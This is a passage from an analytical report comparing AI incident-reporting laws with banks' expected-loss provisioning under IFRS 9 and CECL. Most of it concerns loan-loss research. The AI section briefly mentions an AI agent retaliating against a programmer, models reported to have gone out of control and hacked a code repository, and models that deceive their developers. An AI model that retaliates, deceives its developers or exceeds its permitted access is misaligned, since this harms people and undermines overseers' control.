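The study was small, and the team both chose the incidents and assessed its own procedure. The team acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. It also did not check each of the ten incidents against SB 53 or the AI Act. The study is good evidence of gaps in the laws' wording, but it cannot show how many incidents the laws will miss.

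### What an incident record adds to a forecast

Forecasters can model only the failures they have thought of. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that pre-release checks will miss some dangers because people use general-purpose models in many settings and some abilities may emerge only after release. Few risk analysts would have listed as a risk an AI agent that retaliates against a programmer for rejecting its code. Once somebody records such a case, other developers can test for it.

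Developers can also use incident records to estimate risk. A bank can estimate the probability of default because it has files on thousands of past borrowers. An AI developer needs similar records to estimate how often its safeguards fail, or how much damage a typical misuse causes. Wei and Heim list evaluating safeguards and pricing insurance among the uses of incident data. The EU code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires signatories to take serious incidents into account when they assess a model's risks, and to widen or repeat the assessment if necessary. It also requires them to keep relevant information before anything goes wrong, because by the time a developer notices an incident, data from the period before it may already be lost.

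An incident can also persuade people who distrust forecasts, because they can dispute a risk model's assumptions more easily than an event that has already happened. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, reports that Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 in light of OpenAI's admission that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code. That incident grew out of a cybersecurity test, so it is debatable whether it would have met the bill's definition.

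SB 53 has a similar purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it requires developers to disclose now what they know about risks, so that legislators can base later and perhaps stricter rules on it. On this view, a trigger that requires only a report can still be useful, provided the reports arrive.

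### Underreporting

Gomez and colleagues observe that in most kinds of AI incident, the developer is almost the only party that can see the danger before harm occurs, but also has the least incentive to report it. Many banks in a similar position delayed their provisions. A developer that reports an incident risks lawsuits and bad publicity, while the penalty under SB 53 for not reporting is small and applies only if someone finds out.

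Drafters have tried to make reporting less risky for companies. California keeps the reports out of its public records, and the EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts whether the EU principle will hold in practice (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Wei and Heim explain that a reporting system can aim to help an industry learn from its mistakes or to hold companies responsible for them, but few systems do both well because people who fear a fine keep quiet. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

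Aviation shows that high reporting rates are possible. One study estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total. However, a bird strike is easy to recognize and several people usually notice it, while misuse of an AI model may leave traces only in the developer's own logs.

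California accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers, and it protects employees who warn about serious dangers. Nobody can yet judge how well this works. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymized totals. A low total could mean that the models are safe or that developers are not looking for incidents. Developers that search hardest will tend to report the most, so a regulator that restricted models according to the number of reports would penalize the most careful companies.

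### Disputed causation

These rules all require a connection between the model and the harm, which is often unclear. In the alleged ricin plot, the accused already knew some toxicology, so even proof that they had consulted a chatbot would not show whether it made a difference. SB 53 requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, and it excludes information that people could have found in a similar form elsewhere. A developer could dispute either point for a long time. Since the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, a company that has not yet decided whether its model was responsible can claim that the period has not started.

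The EU rules leave less room for delay. Providers of high-risk systems must report when there is a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, and after a death they must report as soon as they suspect one. Indirect causes count too. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* reports that the Commission's draft also considers harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. This lower standard of proof will lead to reports of harm that AI did not cause. That is a minor drawback if the only consequence is an investigation, but it would be harder to accept if a suspected link could lead straight to a recall.

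When harm accumulates, the usual question of whether it would have happened without the AI may have no answer in an individual case. Gomez and colleagues found this problem with both the Grok images and the psychological harm. Nobody can say which conversation pushed a particular user into psychosis, but comparing large groups of users might show that a chatbot had raised the rate of psychosis.

### Harms too rare or too large to wait for

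An incident-based trigger works best for harms that are frequent and small enough for people to learn from the first few. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic, the first incident could be the catastrophe, and a report 15 days later would help investigators but few of the victims. Because such events are rare, years without one are weak evidence that the risk is low. Some lesser events are also irreversible, such as the theft of a model's weights, because the developer cannot shut down the stolen copies.

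Part of the remedy is to choose an earlier event as the trigger. The World Health Organization's rules require a country to report a single case of smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads. Gomez and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI when severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. A developer would then have to report a theft of model weights on the day it discovered the theft. They find only one clause in SB 53 that works this way, which covers models that deceive their developers. The AI Kill Switch Act has several such clauses.

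Incident reporting still begins only after something has gone wrong outside a test, which may be too late for the gravest dangers. SB 53 therefore also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty of up to $1 million. The law thus combines an incident-based trigger with capability thresholds, but each developer writes its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Unlike an incident report, a safety framework can keep a dangerous model off the market if the developer has written it that way.

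## How banks used their judgment under expected-loss rules

A developer that writes its own thresholds usually also judges whether its model has reached them. Banks have had a similar power since 2018, because under IFRS 9 their own estimates of default risk largely determine whether a loan stays in stage 1 or moves to stage 2. European banks report these estimates to central banks loan by loan, so economists can compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower.

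### The cliff between stage 1 and stage 2

In the earlier example, the loan of 1,000 euros has five years left, and a default would cost the bank 400 euros. The borrower's business then weakens, and the bank raises its estimate of the yearly default probability from 1% to 3%.

| Yearly default probability | Provision for one year (stage 1) | Provision for all five years (stage 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 euros | 19.6 euros |
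| 3% | 12 euros | 56.5 euros |

If the loan stays in stage 1, the provision rises from 4 to 12 euros. If the bank decides that credit risk has risen significantly, the loan moves to stage 2 and the provision rises to 56.5 euros, because it must now cover the 14.1% chance (1 − 0.97⁵) that the borrower defaults at some point in the five years. Of that 52.5-euro increase, 8 euros come from the higher risk and 44.5 from stage 2's longer horizon.

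Another way to divide the 52.5 euros is more favorable to the rule. The loan's expected lifetime loss has risen by 36.9 euros, from 19.6 to 56.5. The other 15.6 euros are losses that the bank expected from the first day but did not have to provide for in stage 1. Divided this way, most of the jump is a real increase in expected losses, which a bank under CECL would record too. But a manager who has to classify the loan cares about the 44.5 euros, since that is the extra provision the bank avoids by keeping a 3% loan in stage 1.

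Suppose the bank moves a loan like this one to stage 2 when its probability of default reaches 3%. The provision is 11.6 euros at 2.9% and 56.5 euros at 3%. Nobody can estimate a company's chance of default to a tenth of a percentage point, so the manager could defend either estimate. If a tenth of the bank's hundred thousand loans moved to stage 2 in this way, the bank would need another 525,000 euros of provisions, about a quarter of its 2 million euros of headroom.

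Real cliffs tend to be lower, partly because many loans have fewer years to run. A loan with a year or less to run has no cliff. *Limitations of Implementing an Expected Credit Loss Model* (Bischof, Haselmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that in European banks' first accounts under IFRS 9, provisions were about eight times as large for stage 2 loans as for stage 1 loans. Behn and Couaillier compared provisions just before and just after loans moved to stage 2 and found a smaller increase, from an average of 1.0% of the loan to 3.8%. A loan about to move to stage 2 probably carries a larger provision than a typical stage 1 loan, which would explain some of the difference.

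### German banks and the investment-grade line

Jannis Bischof and three colleagues studied whether German banks adjusted their estimates to avoid the cliff. Germany suits this question because its banks follow two sets of accounting rules. Banks with shares or bonds on a regulated market must use the international standards, while most others use German rules, which did not change when IFRS 9 took effect. Many companies borrow from both kinds of bank. Loan contracts usually provide that a company in default to one lender is in default to all, so two banks should estimate about the same default probability for the same company, whatever the terms of their loans.

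The data came from the German central bank (Bundesbank) credit register, which covers corporate loans of at least 1 million euros. The sample included 81 banks that had to adopt IFRS 9 and 470 that did not. Bischof and colleagues compared 2015, before banks began to prepare for the new rule, with 2018, its first year. Banks under German rules do not sort their loans into stages, so the team sorted the loans of both groups, using the default probabilities the banks had reported and criteria common in the industry.

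Those criteria use credit ratings, which run from AAA for the safest borrowers down to D for those in default. A rating of BBB- or better is investment grade, and the next rating down is BB+. A loan that began as investment grade moves to stage 2 when its rating falls to BB+ or lower. A loan that began below investment grade moves to stage 2 when its rating falls by two or more steps.

When an affected and an unaffected bank lent to the same company, the affected bank became 7.27 percentage points less likely to have its loan in stage 2. The team estimated that about 21% of the affected banks' loans would otherwise have been in stage 2, so roughly a third of those loans were missing. Stage 2 loans account for about 70% of the extra provisions under IFRS 9, so the more favorable ratings removed about 24% of the reform's intended effect (roughly a third of 70%). The figure is rough. The team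 also equates the 7.27 points with half of the stage 2 loans that affected banks held before the reform, which would make the share about 35%.

The affected banks were larger than the others, so the gap might reflect some other change in how large banks rated companies between 2015 and 2018. If so, it should have appeared all along the rating scale. Bischof and colleagues repeated the test with twelve imaginary cut-offs. The gap was widest at the real cut-off, between BBB- and BB+, and disappeared more than one step away from it. That cut-off has no comparable importance in capital rules, so a change in how strictly large banks were supervised would not explain why the ratings diverged there.

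The gap was also wider for loans with at least five years left and for borrowers to whom the bank had lent a lot, where a move to stage 2 costs more. Banks with little capital headroom were less likely to put a loan in stage 2 than banks with plenty. The affected banks seem mainly to have avoided downgrades, perhaps because leaving a rating unchanged attracts fewer questions than lowering it and raising it again. The team found no gap in stage 3, where IFRS 9 had changed little.

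This evidence is indirect, since it includes no admission by a banker and the researchers reconstructed the stages themselves. But honest differences of opinion about borrowers would be unlikely to cluster at the one rating where optimism benefited the bank.

The affected banks also changed whom they lent to. They were 11.2 percentage points more likely than unaffected banks to end a relationship with a borrower who was still in stage 1 but rated BBB or lower, and whose loan might therefore need a large provision later. They did not withdraw noticeably from borrowers already in stage 2. Bischof and colleagues conclude that the withdrawal made up for some of the harm from flattering ratings, because it left the banks with fewer loans that could hurt them in a recession.

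The affected banks' new lending makes this less reassuring. They were less likely than unaffected banks to start lending to companies rated BBB or BBB-, just above the accounting threshold, but equally or slightly more likely to take on companies below it. A bank that only wanted to reduce risk would have turned away the weaker companies first. Some reasonably sound companies apparently lost access to credit because they were close to the threshold.

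### Loans on the way to default

The German study ends with the first year of IFRS 9, when the economy was growing. Behn and Couaillier followed corporate loans across the euro area from late 2018 to the end of 2022, through the pandemic and the jump in energy prices that came with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Their data included about 30 million quarterly observations, each covering one bank's lending to one company, from 1,721 banks. About 85% of the observations fell under IFRS 9 and the rest under national rules, most of which resemble the incurred-loss rule.

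IFRS 9 led banks to set aside more for loan losses in advance. When two banks lent to the same company in the same quarter, the bank using IFRS 9 set aside about half a percentage point more of the loan than the bank using national rules. That is a meaningful difference, given that the average provision in the sample was 4.3%.

The results look worse for loans that went on to default. About half of the IFRS 9 loans were still in stage 1 two quarters before default, and about 35% were still there one quarter before. Even the loans in stage 2 had modest provisions, averaging 8.5% of the loan just before default. Banks still made most of their provisions at default or shortly afterwards, much as under national rules.

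Provisions can jump at default even if a bank was not slow to recognise the risk. In the example, the bank sets aside 14.1% of the loss that a default would cause on a stage 2 loan with a 14.1% chance of default. If the estimates are right, the provisions on a thousand such loans cover the losses on the 141 or so that fail, although the provision on each failed loan still has to rise sevenfold. The third of defaulting loans that were in stage 1 a few months earlier are harder to excuse. Some companies fail without warning, and Behn and Couaillier leave open whether the banks were unable to see the trouble or unwilling to record it.

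Behn and Couaillier's comparison of strong and weak banks suggests that unwillingness to set money aside played a part. They describe the banks' strategy as "provisioning as much as you can afford". Among banks lending to the same company in the same quarter, a bank with 5.8 percentage points less capital headroom (one standard deviation in the sample) set aside about half a percentage point less. Banks with little headroom also moved fewer loans to stage 2, and raised provisions by less on those they did move.

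Some of this happened under national rules too, but IFRS 9 seems to have widened the differences around defaults. In the quarter of default, a bank with one standard deviation more headroom had a provision 2.8 percentage points higher under IFRS 9. Under national rules the differences were smaller, and before default they were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Banks used their judgment more in setting the size of the provision than in choosing the stage, at least in the raw figures. In the last quarter before default, banks with above-median headroom had 65.2% of their loans in stage 2, compared with 63.4% for the others.

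During the energy shock of 2022, forecasts worked as the reformers had hoped. Banks using IFRS 9 raised provisions more for companies in energy-intensive industries than banks under national rules did, before any wave of defaults. Headroom mattered here too. Banks with more of it raised provisions further for all their borrowers, regardless of how much energy the borrowers used.

Behn and Couaillier see both a benefit and a risk in this flexibility. A weak bank that spreads its provisions over several quarters may be able to keep lending through a short crisis. But if the crisis lasts, the bank will have set aside too little to cover its losses, and investors and supervisors will learn of the problem late.

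### The 30-day backstop

IFRS 9 presumes that credit risk has risen significantly once a payment is more than 30 days late, a check that needs no forecast. The presumption is a backstop, so a bank should normally have moved the loan to stage 2 before it applies. Auditors can easily verify it because the bank's records show when a payment was late.

Although IFRS 9 is forward-looking, its firmest trigger is a missed payment, an event that has already happened and that could justify a provision even under the old rule, IAS 39. This backstop also comes late. Lenders often treat a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late, so a borrower who simply stops paying spends only about two months in stage 2. About half of the defaulting loans in the euro-area data were in stage 2 two quarters before default, so banks must have moved most of those on other grounds. The backstop limits how long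 a bank can ignore a borrower in trouble, but it cannot replace the judgment that IFRS 9 requires.

A lender also has some control over whether a payment counts as late. It can defer an instalment, extend the loan or accept a partial payment, and each can be a sensible way to help a borrower through temporary difficulty. But if the lender is too generous, a loan the borrower will never repay can look healthy for a long time.

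The Canadian lender goeasy may have recognized credit losses late. It is not a bank, but it applies IFRS 9 and lends to consumers with weak credit records. In March 2026 it reported write-offs of C$331 million for the last quarter of 2025. These included C$178 million that investors had not expected, nearly two-thirds of its profit for 2024, and its shares fell by as much as 60%. A lender writes off a loan when it gives up on the money, which should not surprise anyone if earlier provisions have covered the loss. Prasad Gollakota, a former banker, argued in his IFR column *Goeasy shows that it's still too easy to hide a credit loss* (2026) that the write-offs looked like a late admission. He was writing as an outsider, and the column does not establish which of the company's judgments caused the delay.

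### Management overlays

Banks estimate default probabilities with statistical models fitted to past defaults. A model built before 2018 has no data on a pandemic or a sudden loss of Russian gas. Managers who think the model is missing such a danger can manually add an amount, called an overlay, to its result. Banks came to rely on overlays during the pandemic.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reviewed the use of overlays at 51 of them. According to its report *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), overlays made up roughly a quarter of the provisions on stage 1 and 2 loans at the end of 2023, and the share showed no sign of falling. The ECB accepted overlays in principle. It considered them the best available method where banks lack data, better than forcing a new risk into a model that cannot handle it and much better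 than leaving the risk out.

Some banks told the ECB that their models already covered new risks through forecasts of national income. The ECB thought this too crude. A trade war might leave national income unchanged while bankrupting companies that depend on exports, and a model based only on national income would not predict those bankruptcies.

Overlays also gave managers a way to adjust profits. Banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays, but their model-based provisions showed no such pattern. The ECB took this as a sign that banks were managing their earnings, because if profitable banks had just made riskier loans, their model-based provisions should have been larger too. The SEC had the same concern when it challenged SunTrust's reserves in 1998. The ECB's evidence is limited because it compares 51 banks on a single date and doesn't track how each bank's overlays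 change with its profits.

The review's most serious criticism was that many banks added an overlay for a new danger but left the affected loans in stage 1. Suppose 20,000 of the example bank's 100,000 loans are to companies that depend on cheap gas, and managers think an energy crisis has tripled their default probability from 1% to 3%. If the bank adds only the extra one-year loss, the overlay is 8 euros a loan, or 160,000 euros. If it also moves the loans to stage 2, as their tripled risk would suggest, the extra provision is 52.5 euros a loan, or 1.05 million euros. The bank acknowledges the danger in both cases, but in the first it sets aside only about a seventh as much.

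By the end of 2023, 49% of the banks let their overlays and similar adjustments affect staging at least in part, up from 43% a year before. The banks that did not had lower provisions and fewer loans in stage 2. The ECB's general explanation was that credit losses are lopsided, with many small ones and a few very large, so the more information a bank gathers, the more it tends to have to set aside. It concluded that there are "natural incentives for banks not to improve their accounting quality".

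Pressure from the supervisor changed some behaviour. After the ECB sent recommendations to individual banks, the share that made provisions for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% to 55% within a year. A third of the banks still relied too heavily on subjective judgment, and the ECB noted it could order a bank to apply a particular provisioning policy.

Overlays have since shrunk. *Financial reporting of European banks 2026* (2026), a study of 2025 annual reports by the audit firm Forvis Mazars, found that overlays and the share of loans covered by provisions both continued to fall on average, even though banks were lending more and described the outlook as uncertain. At some banks, however, top-level adjustments were still at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak, according to *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) by the consultancy d-fine, which says they give banks considerable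 room to manage earnings. The totals don't show whether a bank's overlay fell because its models improved or because its managers stopped worrying.

### Earlier provisions, and disagreement about weak banks

The wider research is more favourable to IFRS 9 than the two loan-level studies might suggest. In *Insights From Academic Research on IFRS 9*, Zang, Kabir and Scott (2026) reviewed 35 empirical articles, about half of them on provisions and other impairment losses. They conclude that firms recognise losses earlier than under IAS 39 and that provisions have become less procyclical. They also find that managers' incentives and the strength of enforcement in each country affect the results.

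This is compatible with banks still making most of their provisions at default. Researchers usually call provisions timely if they are larger in the year before bad loans increase, so even a small shift toward earlier provisions counts as progress. IFRS 9 did bring some provisions forward. In a sample of 189 banks that adopted it in 2018, more than nine in ten raised their provisions on the first day, by 20% on average, according to the IASB's *Review of academic literature* (2023), a staff paper. The same review describes a case study that applied the principles of IFRS 9 to Greek government bonds between 2009 and 2011. It found that the new rule would have produced earlier provisions than the old one, but that they would still have been late and small compared with the fall in the bonds' market value.

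The evidence on earnings management is mixed. Oberson (2021) studied 69 banks and found that provisions followed profits more closely after IFRS 9 took effect. López-Espinosa, Ormazabal and Sakasai (2021) compared 293 banks from 74 countries and found no sign that the new rule led banks to use provisions to smooth profits or meet capital requirements. Managers' pay may be one reason for such differences, according to an experiment that the IASB staff also cite. Participants who set reserves under an expected-loss rule managed earnings more under some bonus schemes, but not when their pay depended on profits over the whole economic cycle. Under every scheme, the gain from more adequate reserves outweighed any extra manipulation.

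The most direct challenge to the finding that banks with little capital set aside less for loan losses comes from a master's thesis. *IFRS 9 Impairment Provisioning Determinants* (Puuska, 2025) used public data on 127 European banks up to the middle of 2024 to repeat the 2024 study by Novotny-Farkas and colleagues that had reported this effect, and did not find it. The thesis still found other suspected patterns. Banks set aside more when their profits were high, and provisions rose sharply once loans had stopped performing.

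Differences in the data may account for the disagreement about capital. Puuska compared whole banks, and a bank with little capital often has worse loans, which need larger provisions. In the euro-area register, banks with below-median headroom had higher provisions than the others in 2018 because 5.2% of their loans were non-performing, compared with 3.0% at the other banks. But when two banks lent to the same company, the bank with less headroom tended to set aside less. A study of whole banks may not fully correct for loan quality, so the same-borrower evidence from Behn and Couaillier deserves more weight here. That evidence is not conclusive either, because headroom was not assigned to banks at random, and cautious managers may choose both more capital and larger provisions.

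The effect may also have faded because fewer banks have been short of capital. According to the European Banking Authority's *Risk assessment report* (2026), European banks had capital headroom of close to 5 percentage points in early 2026 and capital ratios near record highs, though banks differed widely. A bank with that much headroom has little to gain from understating its expected losses. The incentive will return when losses mount, which is also when accurate provisions matter most.

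### Would a better rule help?

CECL removes the cliff by requiring lifetime provisions from the first day, so a bank gains nothing by keeping a loan on one side of a line. But it still gains from optimistic estimates. Estimating a yearly default probability of 2% instead of 3% on the five-year loan would save it about 18 euros, while the same change would save only 4 euros on a loan in stage 1 of IFRS 9. Researchers would also find this optimism harder to detect, because it would be spread across the whole portfolio instead of clustering at a single point, as the German ratings did.

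Bischof and colleagues doubt that any redesign of the forecasts would solve the problem. Banks compete for borrowers, and the bank with the most pessimistic view of a company bears the highest cost of lending to it, so competition favors optimistic forecasts. Supervisors would have to check complex models full of subjective judgments, which is expensive and often inconclusive. They suggest that a blanket adjustment to provisions, like the one Spain once used, could help even under an expected-loss rule. Such an adjustment leaves out much of what a bank knows about its borrowers, but it also gives the bank less to manipulate.

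Another check is to compare different banks' estimates for the same company. The German and euro-area studies detected flattering estimates this way, and a supervisor with access to a credit register can do the same. An AI developer is normally the only organisation that estimates its model's risk with full access to the model. A regulator that wanted a similar check would need at least one other organisation to assess the same model independently, preferably one whose costs do not depend on the result.

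## Covid-19: whether expected-loss rules deepened the fall in lending

Banks can weaken an expected-loss rule by rating their loans too favorably, but some economists worried more about what would happen if banks followed the rule. When a recession begins, all banks get the same bad news at about the same time. If they all raise their provisions in response, they all lose capital and may cut lending just when firms most need credit. The pandemic tested this concern in early 2020, two years after IFRS 9 took effect and only weeks after many large American banks had adopted CECL.

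### How a worse forecast reduces lending

Suppose the example bank, with its 100,000 five-year loans of 1,000 euros each, has made its initial provisions and still has 2 million euros of headroom. After news of a pandemic, the bank raises its estimate of the yearly default probability from 1% to 3% on every loan, although no borrower has missed a payment.

| Rule | Extra provisions | Headroom left |
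|---|---|---|
| Incurred loss | 0 | 2 million euros |
| IFRS 9, all loans stay in stage 1 | 0.8 million euros | 1.2 million euros |
| IFRS 9, a fifth of the loans move to stage 2 | 1.69 million euros | 0.31 million euros |
| CECL | 3.69 million euros | None, with a shortfall of 1.69 million |

New loans also cost the bank more. Before the news, a loan of 1,000 euros requires 80 euros of capital and, under CECL, a provision of 19.6 euros. After the news, the provision is 56.5 euros, so the owners have to put up about 137 euros instead of 100. Even a bank with plenty of headroom then faces a choice between charging more interest and declining to lend.

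Early provisions also help the bank by reducing the amount it must add when a loan goes bad. In *The Effect of the Current Expected Credit Loss Approach on Banks’ Lending*, Chen, Dou and colleagues (2024) expected this benefit to be the smaller effect in a sudden recession. It applies only to the minority of loans that go bad, while CECL's longer horizon raises provisions on all the others and on every new loan.

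A bank that had foreseen the recession several years ahead would have built up most of these provisions from its profits in good years. The case for expected-loss rules therefore depends heavily on how well banks can forecast.

### Banks' record as forecasters

Before the pandemic, several economists calculated what CECL would have required of American banks during the crisis of 2007–09. *The procyclicality of loan loss provisions* explains that their answers depended on how well they assumed banks could foresee losses. Covas and Nelson (2018) assumed that banks used an ordinary statistical model of the economy, which performed at least as well as professional forecasters. Its forecasts understated the recession at the start and overstated it during the recovery, and they concluded that CECL would have amplified the cycle. Loudis and Ranish (2019) assumed that banks could foresee their losses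 to the extent that bank share prices had anticipated them. They found CECL slightly less procyclical than the old rule.

Banks' actual forecasts resemble the first assumption more than the second. *Imperfect Expectations in Loan Loss Forecasts* (Bhojraj, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) studies confidential forecasts that 22 large American banks gave their supervisors between 2014 and 2022. Each bank predicted the share of its loans it would write off, after recoveries, in each of the next nine quarters, and later updated those predictions. Losses tended to come in below forecasts that a bank had just raised and above those it had just lowered. If the banks had used new information well, their errors would have been unrelated to the direction of their latest updates.

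The banks overreacted to current conditions, most of all when they forecast distant quarters, and corrected the error gradually as the quarter approached. Bhojraj and colleagues attribute this to a common habit of expecting the future to resemble the present. The banks had little reason to distort these forecasts, which are unpublished and have little influence on stress-test results. A rule that looks further ahead relies more on the distant forecasts, which banks make worst, and the overreaction affected provisions mainly at banks that used CECL, especially those with longer loans.

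The pandemic was harder to foresee than an ordinary recession. Unemployment in the United States jumped from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.7% in April. *Model Risk Under CECL* (Canals-Cerdá, 2026) compares the unemployment rate with professional forecasts made a year earlier. The forecast error reached 9 percentage points in 2020, compared with a pre-pandemic high of 4 points during the recession that followed the banking crisis.

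Banks failed to foresee the recession, then prepared for losses that did not occur. At CECL banks, the stock of provisions peaked in the second quarter of 2020, a quarter earlier and much higher than at banks still using the old rule. The share of loans that banks wrote off fell to record lows as governments sent money to households and firms and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Canals-Cerdá found that banks generally did not fully account for this support in their provisions because they feared it would only delay the losses.

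Canals-Cerdá points out that governments spend more when they expect a worse crisis, and that the spending then reduces the losses. Some of the defaults that banks predicted might have happened if governments had believed a more optimistic forecast, so the banks' forecasts were not simply a false alarm. The same problem makes it hard to judge the accuracy of any warning that people act on, including an estimate of AI risk that leads a developer to hold back a model.

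### A model of one bank through booms and recessions

Abad and colleagues used a mathematical model to separate the effect of the accounting rule from the other effects of a recession. The model has one bank, which takes deposits and lends to companies for an average of five years. The bank can add to its capital only by keeping profits. The economy switches at random between expansions, which last 6.7 years on average, and contractions, which last two years on average.

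Loans are sound, weak or in default, roughly matching the three stages of IFRS 9. In a contraction, the yearly default probability rises from about 0.5% to 1.8% for sound loans and from 6% to 11.5% for weak ones. Sound loans become weak almost twice as often, and each default costs the bank 40% of the loan instead of 30%. The bank knows these figures and the odds of a contraction, so its provisions are right on average, but it cannot tell when a contraction will begin.

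Each year, the bank chooses how much to lend and how much to pay its owners, to maximize the value of their dividends over time. It fails if its capital falls below the regulatory minimum. If it meets the minimum but not an additional buffer, it can't pay dividends or make new loans. Abad and colleagues chose figures to represent a typical euro-area bank around 2018 and ran the model under each accounting rule.

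| Result | Incurred loss | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lending (incurred loss = 100) | 100 | 99.1 | 86.5 |
| Gap in lending between expansions and contractions | 6.9% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Provisions as a share of loans, expansion | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Provisions as a share of loans, contraction | 2.3% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Yearly probability of failure in a contraction | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

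Even under the old rule, the bank lends 6.9% less in contractions, because lending is less profitable when more borrowers default. IFRS 9 adds half a percentage point to this gap, and CECL adds two and a half.

The two rules widen the gap for different reasons. CECL does so mainly by making new loans more costly for the bank. During an expansion, the bank must provide for 2.5% of a sound loan, compared with 0.2% under IFRS 9, and the cost rises further in a contraction. The bank therefore lends 13.5% less on average than under the old rule, while IFRS 9 reduces average lending by only 0.9%. But under CECL the bank also has more capital relative to its loans and fails less often.

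A shortage of capital matters more under IFRS 9, which Abad and colleagues attribute to the jump in provisions between stages 1 and 2. In a contraction, the bank provides for 0.4% of a sound (stage 1) loan but 7.8% of a weak (stage 2) one, so its capital drops when many loans move to stage 2 together. The effect is modest. In contractions, the bank has to go without a dividend in 21.2% of years under IFRS 9, compared with 21.7% under the old rule. But under IFRS 9 it starts from a better position in expansions, so the deterioration is a little sharper.

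The reform probably changed less in practice than it does in the model. In the model, the old rule allows provisions only after a default, although real banks could act on earlier evidence. American supervisors already expected banks to cover a year of losses on most consumer loans and home mortgages, according to Chen and colleagues' presentation. The model's bank also moves every loan to stage 2 as soon as it weakens, which real banks often avoid doing. Abad and colleagues warn against applying their figures to banks with other kinds of loans.

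Fatouh and Giansante (2023), in *The cyclicality of bank credit losses and capital ratios under expected loss*, modelled simplified loan portfolios and reached a more favourable result. They found that expected-loss rules smooth the effect of credit losses on profits and capital as long as economic growth is not very volatile, but growth was very volatile in 2020.

### What a releasable capital buffer gains and costs

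Regulators can try to offset the extra swing in lending with a capital buffer that banks build up in good years and may use in bad ones. Abad and colleagues tested a buffer of 1% of risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier loans more heavily. The regulator phases in the requirement from the second year of an expansion and removes it when a contraction begins.

In one version, the buffer is added to existing requirements. In the other, the regulator permanently lowers another requirement by the same amount, so the total requirement in a long expansion does not change.

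| Effect of the buffer | Incurred loss | IFRS 9 | CECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added to existing requirements** | | | |
| Gap in lending between expansions and contractions | 4.6% | 5.3% | 7.5% |
| Change in average lending | −5.7% | −5.1% | −9.0% |
| Change in probability of failure in a contraction (percentage points) | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| **Replacing part of existing requirements** | | | |
| Gap in lending between expansions and contractions | 4.6% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
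| Change in average lending | +1.5% | +1.8% | +3.8% |
| Change in probability of failure in a contraction (percentage points) | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

The added buffer makes lending steadier because the bank lends much less in expansions, but the bank also lends less in contractions than it would without the buffer. Under CECL, average lending in a contraction falls from 80.2 to 74.1 on the scale of the first table. The bank expects to have to rebuild the buffer later and considers that cost when deciding whether to make a five-year loan. The buffer does support lending in the rare cases where the bank suffers extreme losses.

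The replacement buffer increases lending in both good and bad years, but the bank becomes more likely to fail. Under IFRS 9, its yearly probability of failure in a contraction rises from 2.6% to 3.3%. So, at least in this model, a regulator who wants steadier lending must accept either less lending or banks that are more likely to fail.

### Chinese companies that borrowed from two kinds of bank

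Chinese banks went through the same recession under different rules. Listed banks had to adopt expected-loss provisions by 2018 or 2019, while unlisted banks kept the old method. *When Forward-Looking Accounting Meets an Unexpected Crisis* (Chen and Huang, 2026) uses loan records from one large province from January 2018 to December 2021. The data contain more than 540,000 monthly observations, each covering one company's borrowing from one bank.

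Chen and Huang compared loans to the same company in the same month from banks under each rule. A company that wanted to borrow less should have cut its borrowing from both banks, so a difference between them points to the banks' own decisions. They also compared each company's borrowing from each bank before and after the outbreak, which removes the effect of any lasting preference for one bank.

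After the outbreak, the expected-loss banks were less likely to make a new loan, and the loans they made were 1.7% to 3.2% smaller. They also charged spreads over the benchmark rate that were about 3.3% higher, so a spread of 2 percentage points would have become about 2.07. Fewer of their borrowers defaulted, which suggests that these banks chose borrowers more carefully.

Companies could not fully replace the missing credit. Chen and Huang measured how much of each company's borrowing before the pandemic came from banks using expected-loss rules. Where this share was one standard deviation higher, total bank loans fell by 3.0%, assets by 3.0% and revenue by 3.3%. The differences lasted through all eight quarters the study covered after the outbreak.

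The main weakness is that listed banks differ from unlisted ones in more than their accounting rules. They tend to be larger, regulators watch them more closely, and they probably have better risk controls. Any of these differences could make a bank lend more cautiously in a crisis, even to the same borrower. Chen and Huang respond that lending fell most at the banks whose provisions rose most, and that provisions on loans not yet in default, where the two rules differ most, drove the result. The cuts were also larger for risky borrowers.

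This makes the accounting rule a likely cause, but it is puzzling that the effect lasted so long. A sudden jump in provisions should matter most in the first few months, and the acute phase of the pandemic in China ended well before the two years were up. Listed banks may simply have stayed cautious for longer.

Chen and Huang also estimate that China's 59 listed banks would have lent another 4.37 trillion yuan under the old rule, about 1.4% of the country's total financing at the end of 2021. The figure extends results from one province to the whole country, and they present it only as a rough calculation.

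Yu, Abdullah and Md Nor (2025), in *IFRS 9 and procyclicality of loan loss provision among Chinese regional banks*, found that IFRS 9 made provisions less procyclical at 175 regional banks from 2019 to 2022. This is compatible with Chen and Huang's finding about loans, because a bank can have steadier provisions over several years and still cut lending after a particular shock.

### American banks in the spring of 2020

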